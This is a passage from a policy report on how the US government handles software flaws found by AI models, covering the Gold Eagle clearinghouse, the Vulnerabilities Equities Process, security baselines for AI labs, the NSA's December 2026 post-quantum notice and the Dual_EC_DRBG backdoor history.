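The board should be wary of restricting such a flaw, because other people will soon have the same model. Early access lasts at most 30 days, while a contested VEP case can take five weeks or more. By the time the board has decided, the hypervisor's vendor may have received the model as a trusted partner and searched the same code. The findings of two searches with the same model will probably overlap more than those of two human experts, though not completely.

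### Gold Eagle

In Section 2(d) of the order, Trump told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. The administration launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle, according to Inside Privacy (2026). It is supposed to stop people from scanning the same software twice, check reports of flaws that AI has found, and help get the worst ones fixed first. Companies take part voluntarily. Officials also plan to search for flaws themselves, using models that include Mythos, a senior White House official said in The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

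Published accounts disagree about the path a report takes. *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), by the law firm K&L Gates, describes Gold Eagle as a separate system that collects reports and passes selected ones to VINCE. VINCE is a platform that CERT/CC, the disclosure centre at Carnegie Mellon University, had run since 2020 to connect people who find flaws with vendors. Cybersecurity Dive describes VINCE as the entrance to Gold Eagle, while GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* puts Gold Eagle inside VINCE. A lab's lawyers would want to know which account is right, because the path determines whether the lab is giving an unfixed flaw to a university or to the government.

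The university's role has since shrunk. *New CISA-hosted VINCE-NT system revealed for coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (French, 2026) reports that on 17 September CISA launched a replacement called VINCE-NT, which it hosts and manages itself. K&L Gates had seen some advantage in the old arrangement because Carnegie Mellon's institute must stay independent and free of conflicts of interest. But the institute must also fully disclose its affairs to its sponsor, the Department of War, which includes the NSA. CISA doesn't hack foreign governments, so a lab that worries about the NSA may prefer the new system. However, the Department of War still helps run Gold Eagle.

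### A flaw the vendor already knows about

Now suppose the lab finds the hypervisor flaw, tells the vendor on Monday and tells Gold Eagle on Tuesday. By Tuesday the flaw counts as publicly known under the VEP charter, although hardly anyone has heard of it, so the board can't restrict it and the vendor can start on a patch.

But agencies can use a flaw in that state without asking the board, so any agency whose hackers could read Gold Eagle's reports would have a list of flaws it could still exploit. At the later count, Anthropic's ledger alone had 2,096 flaws that had been reported to maintainers but had no confirmed fix. Few of them would interest a spy, but one good flaw in a server product could be valuable for the weeks or months before customers install the patch.

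### A flaw the clearinghouse hears about first

If the lab tells Gold Eagle about a flaw and nobody tells the vendor, the government has a zero-day that it didn't find. A lawyer could argue that the VEP doesn't apply because receiving a report isn't the same as discovering a flaw. The charter's exemption for security researchers might apply too, since the National Cryptologic Foundation read it as covering reports to bodies such as US-CERT, a government response team that later became part of CISA.

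Gold Eagle's staff will therefore most likely pass the flaw to the vendor without the board ever seeing it. But the exemption from board review depends on an intention to disclose quickly. No public rule for Gold Eagle sets a deadline for telling the vendor or forbids another agency from asking the staff to wait. If the NSA did ask, the flaw would look much more like one the board should review, but nobody outside the government could point this out.

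CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* is more reassuring. The centre forwards reports to vendors "as soon as practical" and normally publishes them after 45 days, even if no patch exists. This limits how long anyone could exploit a report in secret. Before publication, though, the centre may share the details with people who can help solve the problem, including its sponsors. It is unclear whether CISA will keep the 45-day limit for reports that arrive through VINCE-NT.

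The White House could settle the matter with a one-sentence promise to disclose any flaw that outsiders report to it. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre makes this promise. Unless the White House does the same, a lab should tell the vendor first.

### Whether agencies may exploit what labs report

No published rule specific to Gold Eagle bars agencies from using its reports to hack. At the end of July, K&L Gates found no guidance on confidentiality.

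The nearest thing to a ban on using shared flaws for spying is in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Companies can share security vulnerabilities under the Act, and federal agencies may use the shared information only for certain purposes, mainly protecting computer systems, identifying threats and flaws, and dealing with certain serious crimes and dangers. Those purposes don't include breaking into a foreign trade ministry to read its email. An agency could more plausibly argue that breaking into a hostile intelligence service protects American computers.

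The Act may not cover every report. K&L Gates warned that the Act's protections aren't automatic, and that sending a flaw through a university's platform might not count as sharing it with the federal government. The move to a system that CISA hosts probably reduces that problem. But the Act expires on 11 December unless Congress extends it again. Its limits would still apply to information companies had already shared under it, but not to flaws that labs reported after the lapse.

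The law firm Wiley suggested in *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) that contracts for taking part in Gold Eagle could fill such gaps. A lab could ask for a clause that forbids offensive use and names the agencies allowed to read its reports. The lab would still have trouble finding out whether anyone had broken the clause.

### Doubts about the clearinghouse

Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft strategist, saw value in a clearinghouse that checks reports, removes duplicates and sends fixes to everyone affected. But she told Cybersecurity Dive in August that CERT/CC didn't have the money for enough analysts, and that without more of them, reports could wait for weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for the 2027 fiscal year. Carnegie Mellon's institute replied that automation and AI would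 analyse and rank the reports, and CISA has since promised better sorting tools in VINCE-NT. Those should help with the first stage, but in Glasswing the slow stages were those where people had to confirm and repair flaws.

Moussouris also asked why hackers would attack more than a thousand software makers separately when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". At the launch, a White House official told The Record that administrators were building a way to distribute flaws without leaks. SC Media noted in *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) that the administration hadn't explained how it would protect the data. SC Media asked CISA about VINCE-NT's security improvements in September but got no reply before publication.

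A lab could reduce the damage from a theft by leaving out the technical details until a patch exists. The product's name, the flaw's severity and the date the vendor learned of it would be enough to spot many duplicates and chase a slow vendor. With so little information, Gold Eagle's staff would need the vendor to confirm the flaw.

Trust may be harder to fix than capacity. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal immigration agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that companies may hesitate to report a flaw with no fix while they know so little about their legal protection. Moussouris thought that the Treasury lacked the relationships that CISA and CERT/CC had built with researchers and vendors. The administration has a reason for choosing the Treasury, since large banks were among the first companies to use Mythos. CISA responds to the wider complaint that Gold Eagle supplements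 private efforts and doesn't replace them. That response has some merit, because a voluntary clearinghouse can't stop a lab from going straight to a vendor.

The Internet Governance Project (2026) thinks the government should stay out. It cites Glasswing as proof that private companies can find and patch flaws faster by themselves, and argues that antitrust law is no real obstacle because American regulators have long accepted legitimate sharing of security information. The partners' results support this view. Mozilla could patch Firefox quickly because it owns the code and pays engineers to maintain it. The open-source results support it much less, since volunteers had fixed only a few hundred of the flaws after almost five months. Gold Eagle could do the most good by paying for open-source repairs or sending engineers to help.

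AI labs also use software, and the clearinghouse could help them by sending them mitigation advice while a vendor writes a fix. The administration has promised to send defenders prioritised advice but hasn't explained how a lab would qualify to receive it before a patch is public.

### China's two-day rule

Chinese regulations that took effect on 1 September 2021 require companies that provide network products in China to tell the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology about a flaw in those products within two days of learning of it. Officials encourage independent researchers to report flaws but don't require it. Researchers may not give details of an unpublished flaw to foreign organisations other than the product's maker, and they generally must wait for a patch before publishing.

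The ministry soon made clear that it expected companies to tell it about flaws early. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud reported Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used open-source software, to the American foundation that maintains the software. The next month, according to Chinese media, the ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't reported the flaw to it promptly.

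Western researchers have found signs that China's intelligence services benefit from the rule. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that Chinese hackers' growing use of zero-days probably reflected the rule's first full year. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso, writing for the Atlantic Council, traced the compulsory reports to organisations tied to the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Their work is good evidence that Chinese spies can see the reports. The evidence that spies use them is weaker, because Microsoft inferred this from a general rise in attacks, and no public case seems to connect a compulsory report to a specific break-in.

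American labs and vendors can withhold a flaw from their government until a patch is ready, which companies covered by the Chinese rule can't lawfully do. If a lab does report a flaw to Gold Eagle, the 2015 Act may also restrict what agencies do with the report. But both governments can end up with a list of flaws that vendors know about and haven't fixed, and the US government has published no rule that denies the NSA's hackers access to its list.

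The Chinese rule also complicates the advice to tell the vendor first. An American lab that reports a flaw to a manufacturer with customers in China may trigger the two-day reporting deadline. If the manufacturer complies, Chinese officials will learn of the flaw well before most of the American companies that use the product. The lab can make the report less useful to those officials by leaving out the working exploit, but a vendor that receives many mistaken AI reports may refuse to act without one.

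## What a government security baseline can reveal and require

A lab that reports every flaw it finds still doesn't know which flaws its own government is keeping secret. The government can protect the lab from some of them by requiring precautions that work against many flaws at once, and a security baseline is the natural place to do this. But foreign intelligence services can read a published baseline too, and officials who know about a secret flaw may write a rule that fits it closely enough to suggest the flaw exists.

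### The instruments as they stand

In section 5(e) of NSPM-11, the White House told the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of War and the NSA's director to write "baseline AI security practices" by 3 October 2026. Four senior officials review the text before publication, with no deadline. The practices are for the "national security enterprise", which means the Department of War, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role, but not AI labs. If the Pentagon runs a copy of a lab's model on its own servers, the baseline should help protect that copy, but it doesn't cover the original in the lab's data centre.

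The baseline may still reach labs through their contracts. According to the law firm Crowell's analysis, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, this part of the memorandum will probably affect how national security agencies buy AI. Trump also ordered standard methods for testing high-security AI systems, "at appropriate classification levels", and a classified annex to the whole memorandum. A lab that wants to sell to the Pentagon may therefore have to pass tests without being able to read their full details.

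The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies directly to the six companies that signed it, which have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum standards for their internal controls. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight and reports that the White House was considering giving the agreement legal force. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists protections against "unintended system access" among the commitments. That phrase could mean intruders gaining access to a model, or a model gaining access to systems it shouldn't. The second meaning is more likely in an agreement about safety. If so, a lab could meet its January standards without making its weights any harder to steal.

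RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examines seven American compliance regimes, including those for nuclear plants and health care, and outlines three stronger arrangements for AI. Under the strictest, which would need an act of Congress, a new institute in the Commerce Department would set standards for developers of high-risk models, including protection against hostile states. It would inspect developers, have government hackers try to break in, and suspend the operations of those that failed to comply. Under a milder scheme, developers would need a security authorisation before federal agencies could use their models. The mildest would leave certification to an industry consortium. Mitch and colleagues expected voluntary cooperation without any compliance regime, which is roughly what labs have now, to produce the least security.

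The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues is the most demanding of the public documents. It is voluntary, and any lab can adopt it.

| Instrument | Who has to follow it | Theft of a lab's weights | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 baseline practices | National security agencies, and perhaps their contractors | Covers copies that agencies run | Meant for publication after review, but some test methods may stay classified |
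| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | Not clearly covered | The commitments are, but the companies' own standards may not be |
| RAND's compliance regimes | Nobody yet | Covered | Yes |
| Draft SL5 standard | Nobody, unless a lab adopts it | Covered | Yes |

### Five ways to write a requirement

Suppose the NSA is keeping secret a flaw in X, a remote-access product that several AI labs use. The officials writing a baseline know about the flaw and want to protect the labs without revealing it. They could write the requirement in at least five ways.

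| Form | Example | What an adversary could infer | What a lab can act on | Can an auditor check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Be able to stop a state-backed team of a hundred specialists | Almost nothing | The goal, but not the weak point | Only by judgement |
| Specific control | Remove X | Something may be wrong with X | A complete instruction | Yes, easily |
| Broad control | Put every remote-access product behind a separate gateway | Little, if such rules are routine | A clear instruction with no reason | Yes |
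| Classified annex | Cleared staff read about X | Nothing, unless it leaks | A lot, but through very few people | Only with a clearance |
| Pass-or-fail test | Government testers try to reach the weights | Little, if the results stay secret | Something needs fixing | Only that the lab passed |

An outcome requirement leaves the method to the lab, which usually understands its own systems better than a regulator does. But the lab can't plan around a flaw it doesn't know about. Its engineers might argue carefully that they could stop a hundred specialists, and count X among their defences. An auditor can't test that argument by hiring a hundred specialists for a year. If ten testers fail to break in after six weeks, the auditor knows only that the lab can resist an attack of that size.

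Telling labs to remove a specific product protects them best, but it also reveals the most about the secret unless the government has a good public reason for the ban. In September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security ordered federal agencies to remove products made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, noting that Russian law could force the company to help Russian spies. A month later, *The New York Times* reported that Israeli intelligence had broken into Kaspersky's network, watched Russian hackers use its software to search for American secrets, and warned the United States. The public reason could have justified the ban by itself, so the order revealed very little about the Israeli operation. Officials are unlikely to have a similar public reason for banning an ordinary American product.

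A broad control covers X and all its competitors. Engineers know what to install, and an auditor can check compliance by trying to reach the products from outside. The secret is more likely to leak through exemptions. One lab may argue that its remote-access product is unusually secure, and another that installing a gateway would delay a training run. If officials often grant exemptions for other products but never for X, people at the labs will notice. The officials who decide on exemptions should not know the secret about X, or there should be no exemptions.

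The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses something similar to a classified annex. It publishes its design basis threat (the attacker that a power plant must defeat) in general terms, but only authorised people see details such as the attackers' numbers and weapons. An annex for AI labs would have the same drawback as a classified briefing, because few of the people who would have to follow its rules hold clearances. The external auditors that companies hire under the Accord would need clearances too, or they would be certifying a lab without having read all the rules. Secret rules can also be unfair, because a lab that lost a contract for breaking one would have trouble showing the public that officials had treated it badly.

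Government testers can report that a lab failed without explaining how they got in. But a lab that can retake the test often enough can work out how. Suppose one of 16 products caused the failure. The lab disconnects eight of them and asks for a new test. If it passes, the vulnerable product is among those eight; otherwise, it is among the rest. By halving the list each time, the lab finds the product in four tests. Officials could limit retests, but then the lab would have to guess what to repair.

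A pass can also mislead the lab. Testers would hesitate to use a secret exploit against X because the lab's logs might record it, so the lab could pass while X remained vulnerable. An assumed-breach exercise avoids part of this problem because its result doesn't depend on how an intruder got past X.

A broad control, tested from inside the network, is probably the best choice for a flaw like the one in X. Adding an outcome requirement is useful because it makes the lab responsible for weaknesses the officials haven't thought of.

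### What a ban gives away

An adversary can learn from a ban in the same way that it can learn from a lab's sudden shutdown. Suppose a foreign intelligence service thinks there is a 5% chance that the American government knows a secret flaw in X. It expects officials to ban X 90% of the time if they know of such a flaw. It also expects them to ban X 10% of the time if they don't, perhaps because the vendor is slow to answer bug reports. After a ban, the chance that the government knows a flaw is

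0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14, or about 32%.

Now suppose that the government routinely bans whole categories of product, so that X had a 60% chance of being on the list even without a secret flaw. The same ban raises the chance only to

0.045 / (0.045 + 0.95 × 0.6) = 0.045 / 0.615, or about 7%.

This cover would place a heavy burden on labs. If the government knows of secret flaws in five of 100 products like X, officials would ban about 14 products on average under the narrower policy and about 62 under the broader one. The broader policy would therefore make labs replace roughly 48 more products that officials had no secret reason to distrust. A rule that puts the whole category behind a gateway provides similar cover and lets labs keep the products.

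The adversary can also learn something when officials don't ban X. Under the narrower policy, the chance that the government knows of a flaw in X then falls from 5% to about 0.6%. A foreign service that has found its own flaw in X would be reassured by X's absence from the list, because the Americans probably haven't noticed the same flaw. A rule reveals nothing about a flaw only if officials were equally likely to write it whether or not they knew about the flaw.

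The more often officials ban products over flaws that are already public, the less an adversary can learn from the next ban. In early 2024, for example, CISA gave federal civilian agencies about two days to disconnect remote-access products made by Ivanti because attackers were exploiting known flaws in them. A change in a scheduled yearly revision also attracts less attention than an emergency amendment, but waiting for the revision could leave labs exposed for most of a year.

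AI may make this kind of cover less effective by making searches cheaper. Suppose that searching one product costs the foreign service $1 million and would find any flaw the government knows about, and that such a flaw would be worth $10 million to the service. The search is then worthwhile if the chance of a flaw is above 10%, so the service would search X at 32% but not at 7%. If AI cuts the cost of a search to $200,000, the threshold drops to 2%, and the service would search X under either policy. It would also have searched X before any ban, when the chance was 5%.

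### What a baseline can't fix

A baseline can't order labs to patch a flaw that the vendor doesn't know about, because no patch exists and an order that described the flaw would disclose it. Officials can instead require compensating controls, mainly isolation, fewer exposed products and monitoring.

Some invented numbers show how much these measures could help. Suppose ten of a lab's products face the public internet, and in any year a foreign service has a 5% chance of holding a working exploit for each. The chance that it can get through at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. If the lab removes six products, the chance falls to about 19%. If it keeps all ten but puts them behind a gateway that also has a 5% chance of failing, the service needs two exploits, and the chance falls to about 2%.

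The 2% is too optimistic, because a service that can find one exploit is more likely than average to have another, and gateways are a favourite target. Even so, isolation probably protects better than removing products, and neither measure requires officials to say which product worries them.

Monitoring can limit the damage after a break-in. If a lab lets at most one gigabyte a day leave the network that holds its weights, a thief would need nearly three years to remove a one-terabyte model, whichever flaw they used to get in. The limit doesn't protect a training method that fits in an email. Monitoring software also needs broad access to a network, so a flaw in it can be especially damaging. In 2020 Russian hackers got into about nine federal agencies through network-monitoring software made by SolarWinds.

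The officials who write a baseline may know about a security gap that compliant labs don't know about. The Director of National Intelligence and the Department of War are writing the practices under section 5(e), and both have seats on the Equities Review Board. Suppose the baseline requires a gateway, most labs buy the leading one, and the board is keeping a flaw in that gateway secret. The labs have followed the rules and their auditors have certified them, but the NSA knows a way in. In one respect the labs are worse off than they would be without a baseline, because more of them now depend on the same flawed product.

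Officials could leave the gateway off a list of approved products, but readers would notice that the market leader was missing. It would be safer to describe what a gateway must do and let each lab choose one. When a new baseline encourages labs to buy a product with a secret flaw, the board should reopen that flaw's case without waiting for the yearly review.

A baseline could also include a permanent notice that the government may know of unfixed flaws in compliant products. If every edition had the same notice, it would reveal nothing about any particular product. It might stop a security chief from treating a certificate as proof of security.

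### The post-quantum notice

The United States issued a real requirement of this kind on 2 December 2026, when the NSA told the owners, operators and vendors of national security systems to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. Much of the encryption on the internet depends on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a reasonable time, but that a large quantum computer could. Post-quantum cryptography replaces them with problems that should be hard for both. The NSA explained that AI companies had reported "recent discoveries that impact the security of some cryptographic systems", but it didn't say which systems were affected or what the companies had found.

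The *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances*, issued the same day by the White House's cyber office (ONCD) and the two agencies, said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". In *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, a cryptographer told Paoletto that such a warning from the NSA was "quite rare".

Readers began to guess the secret within hours. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves, which browsers and websites commonly use to agree on an encryption key, were probably broken or much weaker than people had thought. The guidance contained several clues. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the NSA told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, some of them widely used for websites. Operators who couldn't switch yet were to use the strongest older methods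 on a 2015 NSA list. That list includes a 384-bit curve but not the common 256-bit curve, P-256, which the NSA had dropped, as Wang (2026) pointed out in *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*

The list alone was weak evidence of a problem with the smaller curves, because the NSA would probably have sent national security users to it anyway. Similarly, a government that always bans whole categories reveals little with one more ban. The announcement revealed more, because in it the NSA said that something in current use was weak. Readers then had only a few common methods to consider, and the list showed which of them the NSA still trusted.

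The NSA could have hidden the discovery much better. It had been urging people to prepare for quantum computers for years, so it could have made the deadlines earlier again and mentioned only quantum computers. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that new purchases for national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods from 1 January, and that an executive order earlier in the year had moved the deadline for federal agencies from 2035 to 2030. The NSA presumably revealed more because operators who had put off the work for years needed a stronger reason to start.

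The requirement was useful even without the technical reason. R Street Institute's *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026) argued that however urgent the discovery is, operators have to list where they use encryption, replace certificates, update firmware, and closely monitor whatever they can't fix. An AI lab could start with the links that carry checkpoints between data centres, because adversaries are already recording encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later.

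But operators had trouble judging how fast to move. R Street Institute noted that the full list of steps would take months or years, and warned that "immediately" should refer to starting the work, not completing it. As of September, only 16 post-quantum products had the certification that federal buyers need.

Outsiders also disagreed about what was broken. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and told people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, the other common method, were affected. Wang concluded that RSA was safe. Rob Joyce, the former White House coordinator, thought people were reading too much into the notices. Soghoian (2026), who collected many of these reactions in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, feared a rushed and expensive upgrade that could take important systems offline. A company with enough staff to replace only one method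 this winter would not have known which one to choose.

In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. The new post-quantum standards were unaffected. The companies confirmed that they had been consulting the government, including on what to disclose and when. They won't publish their methods, and they plan to switch their own systems by the middle of 2027, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*.

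A good reason to withhold the methods is that doing so gives everyone else time to switch, but that time may be short. Two companies separately found weaknesses within months, so a foreign laboratory with a strong enough model could well find them too. The public guesses about elliptic curves have also given that laboratory a place to start.

### When the NSA helps write the rules

The NSA would be a valuable author of a security baseline because it knows how states break into computers, but it may not want to close a weakness it is using. The best-known example of this conflict is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method for generating the random numbers that encryption keys depend on. NIST, the US standards institute, published it in 2006 with the NSA's help.

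The generator uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply a point by a number, but it can't feasibly recover the number from the result. At each step the generator has a secret number s. It uses sQ to produce its output and sP to produce the next secret number. The NSA supplied P and Q without showing how it had chosen them.

Suppose whoever chose the points knew a number d for which P = dQ. That person could take the output point sQ and multiply it by d:

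d × sQ = s × dQ = sP.

The result gives the generator's next secret number, and with it all later outputs and the keys made from them. Computing that number without d isn't feasible. The generator discards 16 bits of each output, but the holder of d can recover them by trying about 65,000 possibilities.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out in 2007 that such a number could exist. NIST kept the method anyway and didn't advise people to stop using it until 2013, after newspapers reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden. Nobody has published d, but the design and the documents are strong evidence that the NSA put a backdoor in the method. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) states this as fact.

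Intruders later exploited this design in firewalls made by the network company Juniper, which used Dual_EC with its own version of Q. In 2012 they secretly replaced that Q with another, which would have let them read customers' supposedly private traffic. Juniper did not announce that it had found unauthorised code until December 2015. An AI security baseline could do similar harm if it required a chip feature, gateway or monitoring tool with a weakness that the NSA knew about.

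The NSA has also strengthened standards for reasons it kept secret. In the 1970s, IBM and the NSA settled on lookup tables for DES, the government's new encryption standard, without fully explaining them, and many people suspected a trick. Around 1990, academic researchers published a powerful attack and found that the DES tables resisted it very well. An IBM designer later confirmed that the designers had known about the attack and kept quiet after talking to the NSA. In 1995, the government made a small change to a standard for fingerprinting files because the NSA had found a flaw that it wouldn't describe. Three years later, French researchers found an attack on the original version that was much less effective against the corrected one.

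DES also shows why outsiders can't simply trust the agency. The NSA's secret advice about the tables made DES stronger, but the agency also supported a key of only 56 bits, which many cryptographers considered too short and which made DES easier for a rich agency to break. By 1998, a specially built machine could find a DES key in less than three days.

The NSA supplied the seeds, or starting values, for the elliptic curves that NIST published in 2000, and people wondered for years whether it had chosen them to create a weakness. In October 2026 Anthropic researchers worked out where the seeds came from. *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (Valsorda, 2026) explains that they came from an ordinary random-number function that started from the time on the computer's clock. One of the rules for choosing among the seeds is still unknown, but there are only about twice as many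 valid seeds as NIST published. This makes deliberate sabotage much less likely, though the curves could still have a mathematical weakness that nobody noticed.

The December notice has led Wang to suspect that the NSA may have known since 2015 how to attack 256-bit curves, and that it dropped P-256 from its approved list for that reason. A simpler explanation is that the 2015 list had to protect information up to top secret, so the NSA might have left out the smaller curve just to have a larger safety margin. Soghoian points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency knew. If it did, an earlier warning could have given everyone years to make the change they now have to rush. Soghoian also thinks that the VEP probably doesn't apply to attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. If so, a weakness that affects far more people than a flaw in X might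 never reach the board.

Keeping the NSA out of an AI security baseline would be a mistake, because a baseline that drew only on public knowledge of attacks would prepare labs for weaker opponents. Soghoian, who shares much of the distrust of the agency, found that the NSA had been the most useful source of technical information after the December notice, while NIST had published only one short statement.

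Labs can reasonably accept some NSA advice without being told the reason for it. If the agency recommends isolating the weights or limiting how much data can leave a network, a lab can choose its own products and check that they work. Labs should be much more careful when the agency recommends a particular product, a fixed number such as P or Q in Dual_EC, or removing an alternative. Someone who would not benefit from a hidden weakness should check those recommendations first. After the Dual_EC affair, an outside panel told NIST in 2014 that it needed enough expertise of its own to assess the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary.

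Before the government publishes the baseline, a cleared official outside the NSA could compare the draft with the list of flaws that the government is keeping secret and look for any requirement that would push labs towards an affected product. The official could then ask for a broader requirement or ask the board to reconsider the flaw, and the published text wouldn't have to show which products had caused concern. But the official would miss any flaws that agencies had kept out of the VEP, because those wouldn't be on the list.
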